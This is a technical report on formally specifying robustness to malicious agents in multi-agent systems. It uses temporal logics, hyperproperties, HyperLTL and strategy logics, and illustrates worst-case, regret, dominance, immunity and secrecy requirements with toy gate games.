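# Formal specification of robustness to malicious agents in multi-agent AI systems

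## Agents, strategies, traces and hyperproperties

Formal specification of robustness to malicious agents means stating, as an exact formula, the requirement that an AI system keep working when some of the agents around it try to make it fail. The system might be a robot in a warehouse full of other firms' robots, or a language model that exchanges messages with other people's language models. Its designer controls only one or a few of the participants.

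A formula for robustness must specify whether the system has to withstand one malicious agent or all of them acting together, whether it must reach its goal or may do slightly worse than it would if every agent were honest, and whether the malicious agent knows the system's plan in advance. Without these details, the formula is neither true nor false. With them, an algorithm can check whether a given system satisfies the formula, at least if the system is small enough.

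Most of the tools come from two older fields. Program verification, which proves that programs and circuits meet their requirements, supplies logics for reasoning about time and a way to treat a system and its surroundings as players in a game. Computer security supplies the idea of an adversary and the discovery that some sensible requirements can't be checked by looking at one run of a system at a time.

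The controller is the agent, or group of agents, whose good performance the formula describes. A co-agent is any other agent in the same system, honest or not. The malicious coalition is the set of co-agents that the formula's author assumes are working together against the controller.

### A system as a game

Verification started with closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. Two natural questions about a closed system are whether all of its runs have some property and whether at least one does. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman point out in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* that open systems, which interact with an environment, raise a third question, which is whether the system can make choices that ensure the property holds whatever the environment chooses. Questions about robustness to malicious agents are of this third kind.

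The model that Alur and colleagues propose for it is the concurrent game structure. It has these parts:

- a number of agents (they write "players");
- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of propositions, which are basic facts such as "the gate is open", and for every state a label, the set of propositions true there;
- for every state and every agent, at least one available action;
- a transition function, which takes the current state and one action from each agent and returns the next state.

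Their small example has two processes, *a* and *b*. Process *a* owns a variable *x* and process *b* owns a variable *y*, both initially false. At each step, a process may leave its variable unchanged or switch it to true, and a true variable stays true. This gives four states, one for each combination of values. All four can follow the first state, since each process has two actions there.

The agents act simultaneously, and this assumption affects what each can force. Alur and colleagues also describe two variants in which *b* is replaced by an environment that can set *y* to any value at every step. In one variant, the environment chooses *y* without seeing what *a* does to *x* in the same step. In the other, it can let *y* depend on the new value of *x*. The two variants have exactly the same possible runs, but only the environment that sees the new value of *x* before choosing *y* can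 keep *x* and *y* equal forever. The set of possible runs therefore does not determine who can force which outcomes. A modeller who is careless about whether the attacker moves second can get the wrong answer even if every run of the model is realistic.

A structure with a single agent is a Kripke structure, the standard model of a closed system. A structure is turn-based if only one agent has a real choice in each state. At a railway crossing, for example, the train asks to enter, and a gate controller then grants, denies or delays the request.

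The running example of this report is the two-gate game. It adapts a game called left-or-right from de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, where one player throws snowballs at one of two windows, the other stands behind one of them, and the thrower wins by choosing the same window. That game has no limit on the number of rounds. The two-gate game has one, and it reverses the winning condition:

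- There are two agents, the controller and one co-agent, and two gates, left and right.
- The game lasts at most *H* rounds, and both agents know *H*.
- In every round the two agents pick a gate at the same moment, neither seeing the other's current pick.
- If the picks differ, the controller passes and the game ends.
- If the picks are equal, the controller does not pass and the next round begins. After *H* rounds with equal picks the game is over and the controller has failed.

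Both agents remember the earlier rounds. While the game is still running, all earlier picks were equal, so an agent that remembers its own picks also knows the other's. Modelled as a game structure, the game needs *H* + 2 states: one for each round about to begin, one for "passed" and one for "failed". Each agent has two actions in a round state, which gives four combinations. Two of these lead to "passed" and two lead onward. In the two final states, neither agent has a choice and the game stays in the same state.

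### Strategies, plays and traces

A strategy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what has happened so far. It is a function from histories, which are finite sequences of states, to actions. "Left in the first round, right in every later round" is a strategy in the two-gate game. A strategy must give an action for every possible history, including those the agent never expects to meet. De Alfaro and colleagues also allow randomised strategies, which return a probability distribution over actions. Tossing a coin in each round is an example.

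A play is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by some combination of actions. When some of the agents have fixed strategies, the plays that remain possible are the outcomes of those strategies. If process *a* above follows the strategy "switch *x* to true at once", its outcomes are all the plays in which *x* is true from the second state on, while *b* can set *y* freely. The outcomes of the controller's strategy include everything that the co-agents could still bring about. A requirement on all the outcomes therefore covers the worst that a malicious coalition can do, without assuming anything about the coalition's goals.

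A trace is what remains of a play when labels replace the states. Suppose that "passed" is a proposition true only in the state of that name, and that "last" is true only when the final round is about to begin. With *H* = 3, a controller that fails in the first round and passes in the second produces the play

round 1, round 2, passed, passed, passed, …

and the trace

∅, ∅, {passed}, {passed}, {passed}, …

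Repeating the final state is a convention. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses it to turn every finished run into an infinite one, which avoids treating finite and infinite runs separately.

Specifications in the logics below can refer only to labels, and the trace above does not show which gates the agents picked. To write a formula about the picks, a designer needs propositions for them. Since labels belong to states, the model then needs extra states that record the latest pair of picks.

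### Talking about time

In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, as a language for requirements on systems that run indefinitely. An LTL formula is true or false at a position in a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first position. On top of "not", "and" and "or", the language has operators that look ahead:

| Operator | Written | True at a position if | Example, at the start of the two-gate game |
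|---|---|---|---|
| next | X φ | φ is true at the following position | X passed: the controller passes in the first round |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every position before that | (¬last) U passed: the controller passes without needing the last round |
| eventually | F φ | φ is true now or at some later position | F passed: the controller passes in some round |
| always | G φ | φ is true now and at every later position | G ¬passed: the controller never passes |

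Only the temporal operators "next" and "until" are basic. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" abbreviates "not eventually not φ". Many papers write ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

The operators can be nested, as in G (request → F grant), which requires a grant at the same position as each request or later. The formula sets no deadline, so it allows any finite delay. The operator U ("until") is stricter than the everyday word, because φ U ψ is false on a trace where ψ never becomes true, even if φ holds forever.

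### Properties of one run and properties of many

An LTL formula sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Clarkson and Schneider accordingly define a trace property as a set of traces. They treat a system as the set *T* of all the traces it can produce, and the system satisfies the trace property *P* if every one of its traces is in *P* (*T* ⊆ *P*). One of their examples is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read from a file, which a program violates if even one of its runs does this.

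Some requirements cannot be checked one execution at a time. The requirement that a web service's mean response time be under a second in each execution is a trace property. It is no longer one if the mean is taken over all executions, because a slow execution is then acceptable if enough fast ones offset it, and the slow execution alone doesn't show whether they do.

For requirements of the second sort, Clarkson and Schneider define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. Since a system is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems. A system *T* satisfies a hyperproperty if *T* is a member of it, whereas *T* satisfies a trace property *P* if *T* is a subset of *P*. Trace properties are a special case, since *P* corresponds to the hyperproperty that is the set of all subsets of *P*.

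The standard example, observational determinism, comes from security. It requires that any two runs with equal public inputs give equal public outputs, so that somebody who sees only public data learns nothing about the secrets. No trace property can express this requirement, because a leak shows only when two runs are compared. Take a program that copies a secret bit into its public output. It has one run with secret 0, which prints 0, and one with secret 1, which prints 1. A program that always prints 0 also has the first run, and a program that always prints 1 also has the second. Neither of these programs leaks anything, so a trace property *P* that expressed the requirement would have to admit both. *P* would then contain both runs of the leaking program and so admit that program as well.

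Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty *k*-safety if every violation can be seen in finite prefixes of at most *k* traces and nothing that happens later can repair it. Observational determinism is a 2-safety hyperproperty. The requirement that a system's runs, taken together, never output all *k* shares of a split secret is *k*-safety.

If a system satisfies a trace property, so does any system with fewer behaviours, which is why a programmer may safely resolve a choice that the specification left open. This is not true of all hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. It satisfies the policy that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret, but if the first two options are removed, it always outputs the secret. Removing behaviours can break only requirements that need some other trace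 to exist. It preserves observational determinism, because any two traces of the smaller system were already traces of the larger one.

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) discusses a nearly identical program. The program may be acceptable if the choice is made by chance, with both output values equally likely, but an adversary who can influence the choice can exploit it to leak information. In effect, a malicious co-agent can remove the harmless options itself by never letting them occur.

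*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) classifies the engineering notion of robustness as a hyperproperty. A robust system should not deviate far from its expected behavior when disturbances occur, and that deviation can only be judged against an undisturbed run. Requiring the controller to pass a gate is therefore a trace property, while requiring it to do almost as well among malicious co-agents as among honest ones is a hyperproperty, because it compares runs.

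### HyperLTL

A set of sets of traces is a fine definition and a hopeless thing to write down in practice. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues therefore designed HyperLTL, which extends LTL in two ways. It gives names to traces, and it lets a formula quantify over them. The grammar fits on two lines:

ψ ::= ∃π. ψ | ∀π. ψ | φ

φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The first line puts a string of quantifiers at the front of the formula. "∀π" means "for every trace π of the system" and "∃π" means "for some trace π of the system". The second line is LTL, except that every proposition has a trace name as a subscript to show which trace it refers to, so a_π means that *a* is true on π. The operators F and G and the remaining connectives are abbreviations, as before. Time advances on all the named traces together, so X φ is true when φ holds after every one of them moves forward one step.

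Observational determinism, with *i* for a public input and *o* for a public output, becomes:

∀π. ∀π′. (i_π ↔ i_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

The formula means that, for all traces π and π′, if *i* has the same value on both at the start, then *o* has the same value on both at every step. The program that copies its secret violates this. If π is the run with secret 0, π′ is the run with secret 1, and both have the same public input, then the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false.

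Small differences in such formulas matter. The one above compares inputs only at the first position, which suits a program that reads its input once. For a system that keeps receiving input, Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties*, state a closely related policy that puts "always" in front of the comparison of inputs too. The choice of propositions matters at least as much. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues mention a program that only counts a secret number down to zero. It satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who times it can learn the number.

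A formula may also mix universal and existential quantifiers. Noninference, another security policy, begins ∀π. ∃π′ and requires that for every trace π there is a trace π′ with the same public inputs and outputs, but with all secret inputs replaced by a dummy value. This requirement is fragile because removing π′ from the system can make it false.

HyperLTL has two limits that matter for malicious agents. First, its quantifiers range over traces, not strategies; quantifying over strategies requires other logics. For example, in the whole two-gate game, the formula ∀π. F passed_π requires the controller to pass on every trace, including those where it chooses badly. Second, HyperLTL cannot express probabilities, which its designers left to future work.

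Model checking determines whether a model of a system, including any controller already in it, satisfies a formula. Synthesis constructs a controller that makes the formula true, or establishes that none exists.

Model checking tests whether a given controller, such as one that always picks left in the two-gate game, passes on every trace. Synthesis looks for any controller that does. In the version that Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner study, synthesis starts from a plant, a model of everything that could happen, whose transitions are either controllable or uncontrollable. The algorithm may discard controllable transitions but must keep all the uncontrollable ones, which represent the adversary. Discarding transitions removes traces. This can only help if the specification is a trace property, but it can violate a formula like noninference by removing a trace that the formula requires.

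## What it can mean to perform well among malicious agents

There are at least six ways to define precisely what it means for a controller to perform well among malicious agents. A controller can satisfy one definition and fail another, so two designers can agree on the requirement and still disagree about whether a given controller meets it.

Let *s* be the controller's strategy, *m* the strategies the co-agents actually follow, and *h* the strategies they would follow if they were honest. If all strategies are deterministic, *s* and *m* together produce exactly one play. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) presents HyperSL, a logic that quantifies over strategies and gives such plays names. In HyperSL, "π : (s, m)" means that π is the play in which the controller follows *s* and the co-agents follow *m*. A temporal formula can then refer to several plays at once, as in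 HyperLTL. Below, "goal" is a proposition that stays true once it becomes true, like "passed" in the two-gate game.

### The worst-case guarantee

The plainest requirement is that the controller reach its goal whatever the co-agents do:

∃s. ∀m. (F goal_π)[π : (s, m)]

ATL\* is a logic that Alur and colleagues designed for open systems. In *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024) interpret its formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F goal as true if the agents in A have strategies that reach the goal whatever strategies the remaining agents use.

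The guarantee does not require an agent to do better when its co-agents are honest. A warehouse robot that drives around the outside of the building on every trip to avoid other robots may well satisfy it, even though its deliveries would be too slow for its customers.

A more serious problem is that sometimes no controller can meet the guarantee. In the parking game, a variant of the running example, two co-agents each park in front of one of the two gates and stay there. The controller sees where they are, picks a gate once, and passes if that gate is free. If the co-agents cover both gates, no controller passes, so the worst-case guarantee is false for every controller. It therefore doesn't distinguish a controller that looks for a free gate from one that drives at the left gate without looking, although the first is preferable.

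When malicious agents can make the goal impossible, a designer can add an assumption that excludes those cases, for instance by requiring success only on plays where some gate stays free. This works if the designer can list in advance every behaviour that makes the goal impossible. Otherwise, performance on a play has to be judged against other plays of the same system.

### Bounded degradation

One such standard is the controller's own performance on a day without attackers. The controller may do at most a stated amount worse under attack:

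∃s. ∀m. G(goal_π′ → X^d goal_π)[π : (s, m), π′ : (s, h)]

Here X^d stands for *d* copies of "next". If the controller reaches its goal at some step among honest co-agents, it must reach it at most *d* steps later among malicious ones. The same idea works with probabilities or average rewards in place of steps.

The strategy *h* needs some care, since the variables of HyperSL range over all strategies and the logic has no name for the honest one. A designer can instead add a proposition "honest" to the model, true for as long as every co-agent has behaved honestly. With the controller already built into the model, HyperLTL is then enough:

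∀π. ∀π′. (G honest_π′) → G(goal_π′ → X^d goal_π)

A controller that always performs badly can satisfy bounded degradation. Suppose that the honest co-agent in the two-gate game always picks right. A controller that also always picks right never passes, so a malicious co-agent cannot make its result worse, and it satisfies the formula for every *d*. A controller that always picks left is better because it passes in the first round when the co-agent is honest, but it fails the requirement because a malicious co-agent can keep it from ever passing by always picking left too. The obvious remedy is to require success on the honest run as well.

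With that addition, however, the requirement again cannot be met in the parking game. If honest co-agents both park on the right, a sensible controller passes on the left and succeeds, but it fails when malicious co-agents block both gates. The run with honest co-agents is therefore the wrong benchmark when a malicious coalition can block every route.

Harsher benchmarks exist too. In one example in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, a robot moves towards a goal while an adversary pushes it, and a third "agent" stands for chance and picks the robot's actual location among the possible ones. Beutner and Finkbeiner require the robot to arrive at least as fast as on any path in the whole system:

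∃x. ∀y. ∃z. ∀a. ∀b. ∀c. ((¬goal_π′) U goal_π)[π : (x, y, z), π′ : (a, b, c)]

The robot follows *x*, the adversary *y* and chance *z*. π′ can be any path, including one on which the adversary pushes the robot towards the goal, so the formula is false if the adversary can always delay the robot by one step. But the formula is lenient about chance, because its "∃z" lets chance favour the robot, so a robot that needs luck can satisfy it.

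### Low regret

A fairer comparison keeps the co-agents as they are and varies the controller. The controller has low regret if no other strategy would have done much better against the same co-agents:

∃s. ∀m. ∀s′. G(goal_π′ → X^d goal_π)[π : (s, m), π′ : (s′, m)]

This benchmark depends on what the co-agents do. In the parking game, if they cover both gates, no *s′* gets through, so regret is zero. If they leave a gate free, the controller that looks takes it, so its regret is always zero. The controller that always drives left has high regret if both co-agents park on the left, leaving the right gate free.

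A close relative is known as good-enough synthesis. Beutner and Finkbeiner express it by requiring, for every play π under the controller's strategy and every play π′ of the system:

(G(in_π ↔ in_π′) ∧ F goal_π′) → F goal_π

The proposition "in" stands for the controller's input. The controller must succeed whenever some play with the same inputs succeeds, but need not succeed otherwise.

If the inputs are the co-agents' actions, good-enough synthesis differs from low regret when co-agents react to the controller. For example, a co-agent might let the controller through if the controller gives way in the first round, and otherwise block it forever. A controller that doesn't give way has regret, since another strategy would have succeeded against this co-agent. But it still satisfies the good-enough formula, because no controller can get through once the co-agent's actions are "block, block,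 block". Good-enough synthesis therefore accepts controllers that provoke the others.

Both formulas also compare the controller's picks with picks that would have been better in hindsight. In the two-gate game, for every sequence of picks by the co-agent, there is a sequence that beats it. But for every deterministic controller, there is a co-agent that happens to match it in every round. The controller then has regret because other picks would have won, even though it had no way of knowing what the co-agent would pick. A comparative requirement removes the impossible cases only if the controller learns in time which case it is in.

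### Dominance

Controllers can also be compared directly. A strategy *s* dominates a rival *r* if it reaches the goal against all co-agents against which *r* does, and against at least one *m* where *r* fails. The first half of this is

∀m. (F goal_π′ → F goal_π)[π : (s, m), π′ : (r, m)]

and the second half is

∃m. (F goal_π ∧ ¬F goal_π′)[π : (s, m), π′ : (r, m)]

Requiring a strategy that does at least as well as every rival against all co-agents is the same as requiring zero regret, except that performance is measured by success or failure instead of steps. The requirement adds ∃s. ∀r to the front of the first formula, and swapping two adjacent "for all" quantifiers doesn't change a formula's meaning.

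A weaker requirement is that no other controller dominates the chosen one. If there are finitely many strategies, at least one meets this requirement, because dominance cannot be cyclic. In the parking game, the requirement rules out the controller that always drives left, because the controller that looks dominates it. In the two-gate game, it rules out none of the 2^H sequences of picks. For any two different sequences, a co-agent that copies the first stops the first controller in every round, while the second controller passes as soon as its pick differs from the copied one. The same holds with the sequences swapped, so neither controller dominates the other.

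### Immunity and (*k*, *t*)-robustness

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, drop the distinction between controller and co-agents. They consider *n* agents with a recommended joint strategy σ, in effect a protocol, and write u_i for the expected utility of agent *i*. The protocol is *t*-immune if, for every set T of at most *t* agents, every way τ_T in which they might behave, and every agent *i* outside T,

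u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ)

where σ_−T is the protocol as followed by everybody outside T. No agent that sticks to the protocol loses anything. This is bounded degradation with a permitted loss of zero, required for every loyal agent and every small coalition.

The deviating agents need not be malicious. Abraham and colleagues include anyone whose utility the designer did not foresee, such as faulty machines and altruists. Their example is the file-sharing network Gnutella, where self-interested users should share no files. Almost 70 percent of users shared none, but the others did. Immunity has an equivalent form in which nature moves first, picks up to *t* agents and changes their utilities. A designer who knows something about the deviators can restrict these changes, for instance to altruism only.

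A specification needs a separate condition for agents who deviate for profit. A protocol is *k*-resilient if no coalition of at most *k* agents can deviate in a way that makes any of its members better off. When *k* = 1, this is a Nash equilibrium. The condition is strong because it rules out deviations that benefit even one member at the expense of the rest of the coalition. Abraham and colleagues choose this version because one agent may have hijacked the other members' machines or may be paying them.

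Resilience does not imply immunity. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with *n* bargaining agents. If all of them stay, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays when somebody has left gets 0. Staying is *k*-resilient for every *k* below *n*, because agents who leave get 1 instead of 2. But if a single irrational agent goes home, the others each get 0 instead of 2.

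Punishment can also make an equilibrium resilient without making it immune. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) points out that equilibrium strategies may punish a deviating user regardless of the effect on other users, so one faulty device can block a whole protocol.

A protocol can be immune and still leave agents worse off than another protocol would, because immunity only compares a protocol with itself. In the bargaining game, "everybody goes home" is immune to any number of deviators, because whoever goes home gets 1 regardless. It is also *k*-resilient for every *k* below *n*. But each agent gets half of what it would get if everyone stayed.

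The combined notion is (*k*, *t*)-robustness. Let C and T be disjoint sets of at most *k* and at most *t* agents. For all such sets, all behaviours γ_C and τ_T, and every *i* in C, Abraham and colleagues require

u_i(σ_−T, τ_T) ≥ u_i(σ_−(C∪T), γ_C, τ_T)

Whatever T does, the members of C gain nothing by leaving the protocol. Taken literally, this inequality does not include immunity. T deviates on both sides, so the damage it causes cancels out, and with *k* = 0 there is no player *i* to constrain. Yet Abraham and colleagues describe (0, *t*)-robustness as *t*-immunity. It is safer to state immunity as a separate condition, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* does. *Gamu Blue* (2024) restates the definitions in words, also includes the protection from harm, and specifies that the protection against profit-seekers covers a single coalition at a time.

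Such protocols do not exist for every game. Abraham and colleagues prove that they exist for jointly computing a function from private inputs, provided that the agents could compute it with a trusted mediator, messages arrive in synchronised rounds, and certain bounds hold. If no agent prefers not knowing the result to knowing it, 3(*t* + *k*) < *n* is enough. If agents strictly prefer to know it and the designer knows their utilities, standard cryptography relaxes the bound to 2*t* + *k* < *n*, though agents may then gain slightly by deviating. With 11 agents, 3 of them arbitrary, the first bound allows no profit-seeking coalition and the second allows one of up to 4 agents. Because agents in T can lie about their inputs, an output counts as correct if it is the right answer for inputs that differ from the true ones in at most *t* places.

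### Reaching the goal without revealing a secret

A malicious agent may prefer watching to blocking. Suppose a robot is heading for one of two depots and must pass a gate without revealing which. If it picks left for one depot and right for the other, its first pick gives the secret away. For a fixed controller, the requirement is:

∀π. ∃π′. F goal_π ∧ (secret_π ↔ ¬secret_π′) ∧ G(seen_π ↔ seen_π′)

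The proposition "secret" takes its value at the start, and "seen" covers everything the observer can see, including its own actions. Every play must reach the goal, and for each play there must be another that looks the same to the observer but has the other value of "secret". This is a form of noninference, also called opacity, and Beutner and Finkbeiner use it as a test case for their model checker.

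One twin is not much protection. In a version with a hundred depots, an observer could narrow the list to two without violating the requirement. Generalised noninterference, which Finkbeiner also writes in HyperLTL, closes this gap:

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G((h_π ↔ h_π″) ∧ (l_π′ ↔ l_π″) ∧ (o_π′ ↔ o_π″))

The propositions *h*, *l* and *o* stand for secret input, public input and output. Any secret input that occurs on some run must be compatible with the public behaviour of any other run, so all hundred depots remain possible. But they need not remain equally likely, and neither formula prevents an observer from learning enough to be 99 percent sure of the depot.

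### Which requirements need several executions

Once the designer has built a deterministic controller into the model, the system is closed, and its traces correspond to what the co-agents might do. The worst-case guarantee then requires F goal to hold on every trace. This is a trace property, so ordinary LTL can express it.

Bounded degradation cannot be specified as a set of acceptable traces. Suppose a controller may take at most 3 more steps under attack than among honest co-agents. One controller takes 2 steps among honest co-agents and 4 under attack, and another takes 7 and 9, so both are acceptable. A third takes 2 and 9, a loss of 7 steps, so it is not. But its honest trace can be the same as the first controller's, and its attacked trace the same as the second's, so any set of traces that admits the first two controllers also admits the third.

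Checking for low regret or dominance requires still more, because both refer to plays of rival controllers. Closing the system deletes exactly those plays, so a designer has to keep the open system to check either property.

| Requirement | What it compares | Where one can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee | nothing; each play counts alone | LTL, for a fixed controller |
| Bounded degradation | attacked and honest plays of one controller | HyperLTL, for a fixed controller |
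| Low regret, in steps | plays of all controllers against the same co-agents | HyperSL |
| Dominance, by success or failure | plays of two controllers against the same co-agents | strategy logic |
| Immunity, with LTL goals | plays with and without deviators, for every small coalition | strategy logic |
| Secrecy | plays that look alike to the observer | HyperLTL, for a fixed controller |

Strategy logic, which appears twice in the table, quantifies over strategies as HyperSL does but evaluates each play separately. It can combine the results with "and", "or" and "not", which is enough to state that one controller succeeds wherever another does, but not that it succeeds sooner. Beutner and Finkbeiner illustrate the difference with Nash equilibria, which strategy logic can express if an agent only cares whether it reaches its goal, but not if it also cares when. Similarly, *Robust Equilibria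 in Concurrent Games* explains that strategy logic can express robust equilibria for LTL goals, but cannot express any equilibria for agents that maximise a long-run average payoff. The drawback of HyperSL's extra expressive power is that no algorithm can model-check every HyperSL formula.

### Choosing the coalition

All of these requirements leave open who is malicious. Usually the designer knows at most a bound *t* on the number of malicious agents, and the coalition T becomes one more thing to quantify over. There are two ways to do it:

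∃s. ∀T with |T| ≤ t. ∀m_T. F goal

∀T with |T| ≤ t. ∃s. ∀m_T. F goal

Here m_T is the behaviour of the malicious agents, and the other co-agents stay honest. The first formula requires one controller that handles every coalition. The second allows a different controller for each coalition, and so assumes the controller knows which agents are malicious.

An example shows how much it helps a controller to know who is malicious. One of two gates is free. The controller can't see which, but ten co-agents can, and each reports a gate, the honest ones truthfully. A controller that knows who is malicious can follow any honest co-agent, so the second formula is true for every *t* up to 9. A controller that doesn't know can follow the majority, which works up to *t* = 4. At *t* = 5, the reports may split five to five whichever gate is free. The controller must then choose the same gate in both cases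 and will be wrong in one of them, so no controller without that knowledge can guarantee success. Beutner and Finkbeiner observe that acting on limited information is itself a hyperproperty, because a strategy must choose the same action on any two plays that the controller can't tell apart.

The definitions of Abraham and colleagues are of the one-for-all kind. They fix the joint strategy first and then let T vary.

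Because the number of agents is finite, "for every T" is shorthand for a long conjunction. With 10 co-agents and *t* = 3, there are 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 coalitions, counting the empty one. If malicious agents can also behave honestly, a controller that withstands a coalition also withstands all its subsets, so only the 120 coalitions of exactly three agents matter for the worst-case guarantee. A single strategy must meet all 120 conditions in the one-for-all version, whereas each condition is a separate problem in the other version.

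Limiting the number of malicious agents isn't always appropriate because, as *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* notes, one person may control several devices on a network and coordinate them. If the ten co-agents belong to four firms, of which at most one is malicious, the designer has to consider five coalitions (the four firms and the empty coalition) instead of the 176 that contain at most three agents, though a firm may have more than three agents.

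Formulas can also compare what different coalitions can guarantee, and so measure how much a single defection worsens the outcome. Beutner and Finkbeiner give an example with a scheduler and two workers. If the scheduler grants a request from both workers, work starts at the next step, and if only one worker has asked, it starts a step later. All three together can therefore guarantee a start one step earlier than the scheduler and the first worker can guarantee on their own. This difference assumes that the scheduler and the first worker know of the second worker's defection when they choose their strategies.

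## The order of the quantifiers

A formula that puts "there is a strategy" before "for every coalition" requires a controller that works without knowing which agents are malicious. The order matters just as much once the designer has fixed the coalition and the formula quantifies over its members' behavior. "The controller succeeds against every adversary" then has at least three readings, and the weakest is true even in some games that no controller can be sure of winning.

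To compare the readings, we treat the malicious coalition as a single co-agent. In round *i*, the controller and the co-agent simultaneously pick c_i and d_i, respectively. The game produces two sequences, *c* = c₁c₂c₃… and *d* = d₁d₂d₃…, which are traces if the model has a proposition for each pick. An objective ψ(c, d) is any condition on the two traces together. In the two-gate game, the objective is that c_i ≠ d_i for at least one *i* up to *H*.

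### Three readings of one sentence

The fixed-plan reading is

∃c. ∀d. ψ(c, d)

The controller commits to its whole sequence of picks before round one and never reacts to anything. The strategy reading is the worst-case guarantee from the previous section:

∃s. ∀m. ψ(c, d), where *c* and *d* are the picks that *s* and *m* produce together

The foresight reading is

∀d. ∃c. ψ(c, d)

Here the controller's picks may depend on everything the co-agent does, including what it has yet to do.

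Designers usually mean the strategy reading, because a deployed controller can react to what it has seen but can't see the future. The fixed-plan reading is therefore too strict, and the foresight reading is too weak. HyperLTL can express those two readings directly but not the strategy reading, because it quantifies over traces. Robot path planners use the ∃∀ order of the fixed-plan reading, for example to find a path at least as good as every alternative, as the section on synthesis describes.

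The fixed-plan reading implies the strategy reading. Suppose the plan *c* works against every *d*, and let *s* be the strategy that plays c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, regardless of what the co-agent does. For any co-agent strategy *m*, playing *s* against *m* produces *c* and some *d*, and ψ(c, d) is true because *c* works against every *d*.

The strategy reading in turn implies the foresight reading. Suppose *s* works against every *m*, and take any trace *d*. One of the co-agent's strategies is to play d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, whatever the controller does. Since *s* works against this strategy too, it produces a trace *c* for which ψ(c, d) is true. This *c* is the trace that the foresight reading requires for *d*.

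The second proof needs a co-agent that can play *d* whatever the controller does. Suppose instead that the controller can lock the co-agent in its garage in round one, and that the objective is that nobody blocks the gate in round two. Locking the garage wins, so the strategy reading is true. But "block the gate in round two" is still one of the co-agent's possible traces, since the controller might have left the garage open, and no *c* meets the objective against that trace, so the foresight reading is false. The implications hold when each agent can produce any of its traces whatever the other does, as they can in the games below.

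Neither converse holds. The parking game with one co-agent instead of two is a counterexample to the first. The co-agent visibly blocks one gate in round one, and the controller drives at a gate in round two, so the objective is c₂ ≠ d₁. The strategy "take the other gate" always succeeds, but a fixed plan has to name a gate in advance and fails if the co-agent blocks that gate.

The two-gate game refutes the other converse. As the discussion of regret showed, every *d* has a *c* that beats it, so the foresight reading is true. But every deterministic strategy *s* has a co-agent *m* that matches it in every round, so the strategy reading is false. The co-agent needn't see the controller's current pick, because *s* and the history determine it. The order of the quantifiers lets *m* depend on *s*, which is realistic if the attacker has a copy of the controller's software. The controller can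 defeat the copying by tossing coins, but only with some probability, as the section on randomised policies discusses.

In the two-gate game, the controller lacks only the co-agent's simultaneous pick, so it would win if it moved slightly later. Other objectives need true foresight. In the announcement game, the controller announces a gate in round one and succeeds if the co-agent picks that gate in round two, so the objective is c₁ = d₂. The foresight reading is true, because for every *d* the controller can announce d₂. But a co-agent that hears the announcement can always pick the other gate, even without a copy of the controller's software. Coin tosses don't help the controller, because the co-agent hears the result.

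One more order is worth having. If ∀m comes before ∃s, the controller may be tailored to the co-agent's program, though it still has to live with how that program reacts. In the two-gate game such a controller exists for every deterministic co-agent, because it can compute the next pick and take the other gate. In the announcement game it doesn't exist for a co-agent that contradicts every announcement. With deterministic strategies throughout, the four conditions compare as follows:

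| Condition | Parking game, one co-agent | Two-gate game | Announcement game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, ∃c. ∀d | false | false | false |
| Strategy, ∃s. ∀m | true | false | false |
| Tailored strategy, ∀m. ∃s | true | true | false |
| Foresight, ∀d. ∃c | true | true | true |

### Skolem functions and causality

A Skolem function takes the objects chosen before a "there exists" and returns the object claimed to exist. For the foresight reading, it is a function *f* that maps every trace *d* to a trace f(d) such that ψ(f(d), d) is true. *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers* (Winter and Zimmermann, 2024) defines Skolem functions for HyperLTL formulas with any string of quantifiers. Each ∃ trace gets a function of the ∀ traces to its left, or a constant if there are none, and the formula is true exactly when suitable functions exist.

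All three readings can now take the same form: some function *f* makes ψ(f(d), d) true for every *d*. They differ only in which functions they allow. The foresight reading allows every function, the fixed-plan reading allows only constant functions, and the strategy reading allows only causal functions, where the controller's pick in round *i* depends only on the co-agent's picks in rounds 1 to *i* − 1. A deterministic strategy may also depend on the controller's own earlier picks, but this adds no functions, because the strategy and the co-agent's earlier picks determine those picks.

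Every constant function is causal, and every causal function is a function, which gives a second proof of both implications. The foresight reading allows far more functions than the other two readings. With two gates and three rounds, the co-agent has 8 traces, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 functions in all. Of these, 2 · 2² · 2⁴ = 128 are causal, since the first pick is free, the second can depend on one earlier pick and the third on two. Only 8 are constant, one for each plan. In the two-gate game, all 128 causal functions fail, but the function that reverses each of the co-agent's picks succeeds.

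A Skolem function can be easy to compute and still not be causal. Suppose that in every round the controller has to make a correct announcement about the next round. A machine that reads the co-agent's trace can produce the correct announcements by reading the next round before writing each one. Winter and Zimmermann point out that a Turing machine can compute only continuous functions, which roughly means that a long stretch of input must determine a long stretch of output. A function is not continuous if its first output depends on whether the co-agent will ever pick left, because no finite stretch of input can show that the co-agent never will.

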